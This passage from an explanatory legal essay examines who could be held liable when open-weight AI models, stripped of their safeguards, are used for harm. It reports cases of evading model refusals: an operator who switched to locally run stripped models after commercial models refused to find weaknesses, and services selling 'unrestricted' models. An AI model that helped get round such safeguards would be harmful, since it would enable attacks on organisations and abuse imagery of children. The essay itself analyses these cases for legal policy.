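If U had attacked the clinic through D's own API, D's logs might have recorded every request. By publishing the weights, D avoided creating that evidence. Ramakrishnan points out that requiring proof of causation can therefore reward a developer for choosing the riskier form of release.

He thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury can fault D for choosing the riskier release without a good reason. Under strict liability, D's reasons would not matter. But the correction only works if V's case reaches a jury, and weak evidence of causation could end the case before then.

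Courts sometimes make it easier for plaintiffs to prove causation. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), writing that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happened, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back to search for a crew member who had gone overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court still held the defendant liable.

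Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency in AI cases when there is strong evidence of carelessness, and one of his examples is a cyberattack that a released model may have made possible. Once V had shown that U used a descendant of D's model, this leniency would help V show that D's carelessness mattered, but it would help much less in identifying the model.

The nearest precedent for that problem is the litigation over DES, a drug given to pregnant women that later harmed some of their daughters. Many daughters could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. A court could similarly divide liability among the developers of every model that might have helped U. But AI models are less interchangeable than DES pills were, because they differ in what they can do and in how carefully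 their developers tested them.

Without such help, V may show that each step is probable but not that the whole chain is. Suppose the jury thinks it 80% likely that U used a stripped model, 90% likely that any such model was made from D's, and 60% likely that U would have failed without it. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 43%. Judges rarely ask juries to multiply probabilities, but a good defence lawyer will make the same point in words.

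### The harm on record

The evidence of harm is strongest for sexual abuse imagery of children. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove such material, counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Under British law, 65% of the videos would fall into the most serious category. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* puts the number of videos at 3,443, up from 13 in 2024. IWF (2026) also found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512, respectively.

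Analysts examined this material themselves, so there is little doubt that it exists. But IWF cautions that its video count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The totals also don't show which models made the images. The best evidence on that is research cited by Casper and colleagues, which found that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material. IWF also links the rise in videos to the wider availability of open video models in 2025.

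In these cases, unlike V's, fine-tuning can add to what the model can do, because offenders can train an image model on abuse imagery. The modifier therefore deserves more of the blame than M does.

There seems to be no published count of fraud victims or losses from stripped models, but there is evidence that criminals can buy uncensored AI services. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus that could generate malware. An advertisement on a hacking forum doesn't show that anyone lost money, and, as with Kriminal, the model behind such a service may be a closed one.

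The most detailed account of a cyberattack is *BOSSAI*, which the security company Acronis published on 4 November 2026. Acronis investigated a lone operator in Taiwan who ran twelve AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, and confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers and the theft of medical and personal data.

The operator used commercial models to build the system, but those models refused to find or exploit weaknesses. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and some lectured the operator on the law. The operator then ran models with their safeguards removed on local machines, but these were less effective and made many mistakes.

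A private company conducted this investigation, and no court has tested its findings. The operator also used open-source tools for automated break-ins, so the stripped models may not have been essential to the confirmed breaches. Still, the case suggests that refusals can obstruct a determined attacker, and that stripped models are useful to someone whose requests other models have refused. No court appears to have held a developer liable for harm done with a stripped copy of its model.

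### Marginal risk and the attack that would have happened anyway

D will argue that U had other options. More generally, this is an argument about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds. NTIA counts this risk only if it differs between open and closed models, is greater than the risk from other technologies or other AI models, and comes from future models rather than those already released. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, supports this approach because it ties regulation to measurable differences instead of speculation.

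Marginal risk concerns everyone a release might affect, while causation in V's case concerns one attacker. Suppose there would be 100 attacks on clinics in a year without D's model and 102 with it, and that attackers use stripped copies of the model in 20 of the 102. Eighteen of those 20 attacks would then have happened anyway. Each of the 20 victims has only a 10% chance of being someone D's release harmed, so all 20 could lose in court, including the two whose injuries the release did cause.

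If D's model was the first that could do this kind of work, the total might instead rise to 118. Eighteen of the 20 attacks would then not have happened without the model, and each victim who claimed that it caused their attack would have a 90% chance of being right.

Timing also matters, because a court judges D's care by what D knew at release, but causation depends on what U could have used on the day of the attack. If D carelessly released its model in January and five rivals published equally capable models by June, U might not have needed D's model for an attack in December. D could then escape liability for a careless decision because other developers made similar ones.

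The Acronis investigation gives V a partial answer. If a real operator tried several models and got help with attacks only from stripped ones, a jury need not accept that any chatbot would have been enough. But stripped versions of many models existed by then, and an operator who could coordinate twelve agents could probably have stripped one himself. U, who relied on M's work, may have had fewer alternatives. V would need evidence of U's skill and of what U tried first.

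### The party who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Some economists would set aside blame and put liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Calabresi, the judge in *Zuchowicz*, developed this idea as a scholar. ICLE applied it to AI in comments on a 2024 NIST draft about the misuse of AI models. ICLE argued that original developers are not always the best placed to prevent harm, and that regulators should not presume them liable for every use of a model. It preferred that courts consider how much control each party had.

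M could have prevented V's injury at no cost by not uploading the file, so on cost alone M should pay. But the threat of liability deters only people who expect to face it. Suppose M has $20,000 and a one in ten chance of being identified and sued successfully. M's expected loss is $2,000, even if the attack does $10 million of damage. Someone with strong views about AI censorship might easily accept that risk.

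Who is best placed to prevent the harm also depends on the type of harm. For biological weapons, D can filter the training text at little cost, and nobody else can do so once the model is trained. When ordinary fine-tuning removes refusals by accident, the firm that did the fine-tuning can test for this, and D can tell it to. For a cyberattack, the clinic may be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost, since keeping backups and installing updates would also protect it against attackers who don't use AI. V could sue the clinic too if it neglected these precautions.

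ICLE's case is therefore a good argument against blanket liability for developers, but it doesn't support exempting them from liability altogether. ICLE accepts that developers can have a duty to take reasonable measures against foreseeable risks. It also described many of AI's risks as largely hypothetical, which is harder to defend after the abuse imagery of 2025 and the attacks Acronis investigated.

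### Who can be found and who can pay

| Party | Can V find them? | Can they pay? | Would liability change what they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, the attacker | Often not | Rarely | Little, if prison does not deter them |
| M, a private individual | Perhaps, through H's records | Rarely | Only if M expects to be identified |
| A firm that fine-tunes a model | Yes | Usually | Yes, it has reason to test the result |
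| A seller of access to stripped models | Often | Perhaps | Yes, it can check its customers |
| H, the host | Yes | Often | Yes, unless Section 230 protects it |
| D, the original developer | Yes | Usually, except after a catastrophe | Yes, but only before release |

People who upload models to Hugging Face often appear only under usernames. A court can order a website to hand over its records on an account, but those may contain just an email address.

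Commercial sellers are easier to reach. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) reports that Abliteration, a start-up that sells access to models with their safeguards removed, launched a cheaper product in October. That same week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites. A company with a name, paying customers and control over its servers has something to lose, and could tighten its checks when a new flaw puts many websites at risk.

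Even a rich developer may be unable to pay for the worst outcomes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The safer release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable one has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves its chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. He adds that a company facing a ruinous claim may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

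Many original developers are also abroad. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open-weight models, and most of the stripped models that Stokel-Walker names were built on Chinese ones. An American court would first need authority over the developer, and offering a free download worldwide may not be enough to establish it. V would then have to collect the money, which is realistic if the developer has an American subsidiary or customers. Otherwise, V might have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, which it might refuse to do. Europe's new product liability rules let a victim claim from the importer of a foreign product, but a model that users download directly may have no importer.

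Insurance could solve part of this problem. A legislature could require developers of the most capable models to carry liability insurance, as it does for drivers, so that V would be paid even if D went out of business. Insurers might also charge less to developers that test stripped copies of their models. But insurers set prices from past losses, and very few losses from stripped models are on record. A single widely copied model could also produce thousands of claims at once, a risk insurers try to avoid. Insurance is also unlikely to pay for what M or U did, because M would not buy a policy and ordinary liability policies generally exclude harm that the insured person intended.

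### Discouraging tests and open release

Liability can also make developers less willing to look for danger. Suppose D removes the safeguards from its own model before release and finds that the model then helps with attacks. The record of that test would show that D knew of the risk, which could help V prove causation and might even justify punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious problem because society learns most of what it knows about the risks of AI models from the companies that make them.

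The problem is somewhat smaller for open-weight models, because outsiders can run many of the same tests. V's expert could remove the safeguards from D's model years later and show the jury what it does without them. If D chose not to test, it would have no record of knowing about the danger, but it could not keep the danger secret. As *Hoover* showed, a jury can also treat a failure to test as carelessness.

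Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to give developers more reason to test. A developer that failed to investigate or disclose a harm it caused could owe extra damages, as could one that did not hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, the directors of such a company could be personally liable. He doubts that these changes would be enough, and wants a law that requires developers to investigate risks and lets independent parties check their work. In 2024 he argued for relying on tort law because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now thinks they are emerging.

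Liability might equally lead to better safeguards. Casper and colleagues observe that private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust protections for open-weight models. Of the ten technical reports they checked, only OpenAI's described tests of deliberate tampering, though the other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. A real prospect of paying damages would give developers a reason to do more of this testing.

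Liability would also give some developers a reason to stop publishing weights. ICLE warns that heavy burdens on American developers could concentrate AI in a few large companies and send users to models from countries with weaker legal protections. This is a prediction about rules that nobody has tried, but the incentives support it. The developers most likely to withdraw are those with money and a presence in the country where victims sue. They may also be the most willing to test their models. If they withdrew, people like U could still use foreign models and every open-weight model already in circulation, while universities and small businesses would have fewer new models to choose from.

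Requiring D to test a copy with its safeguards removed and take worthwhile precautions before release would do less of this damage, because D could keep publishing most models at a predictable cost. But V would then recover from D only if D had skipped a step that would probably have prevented the attack, and would often recover nothing.
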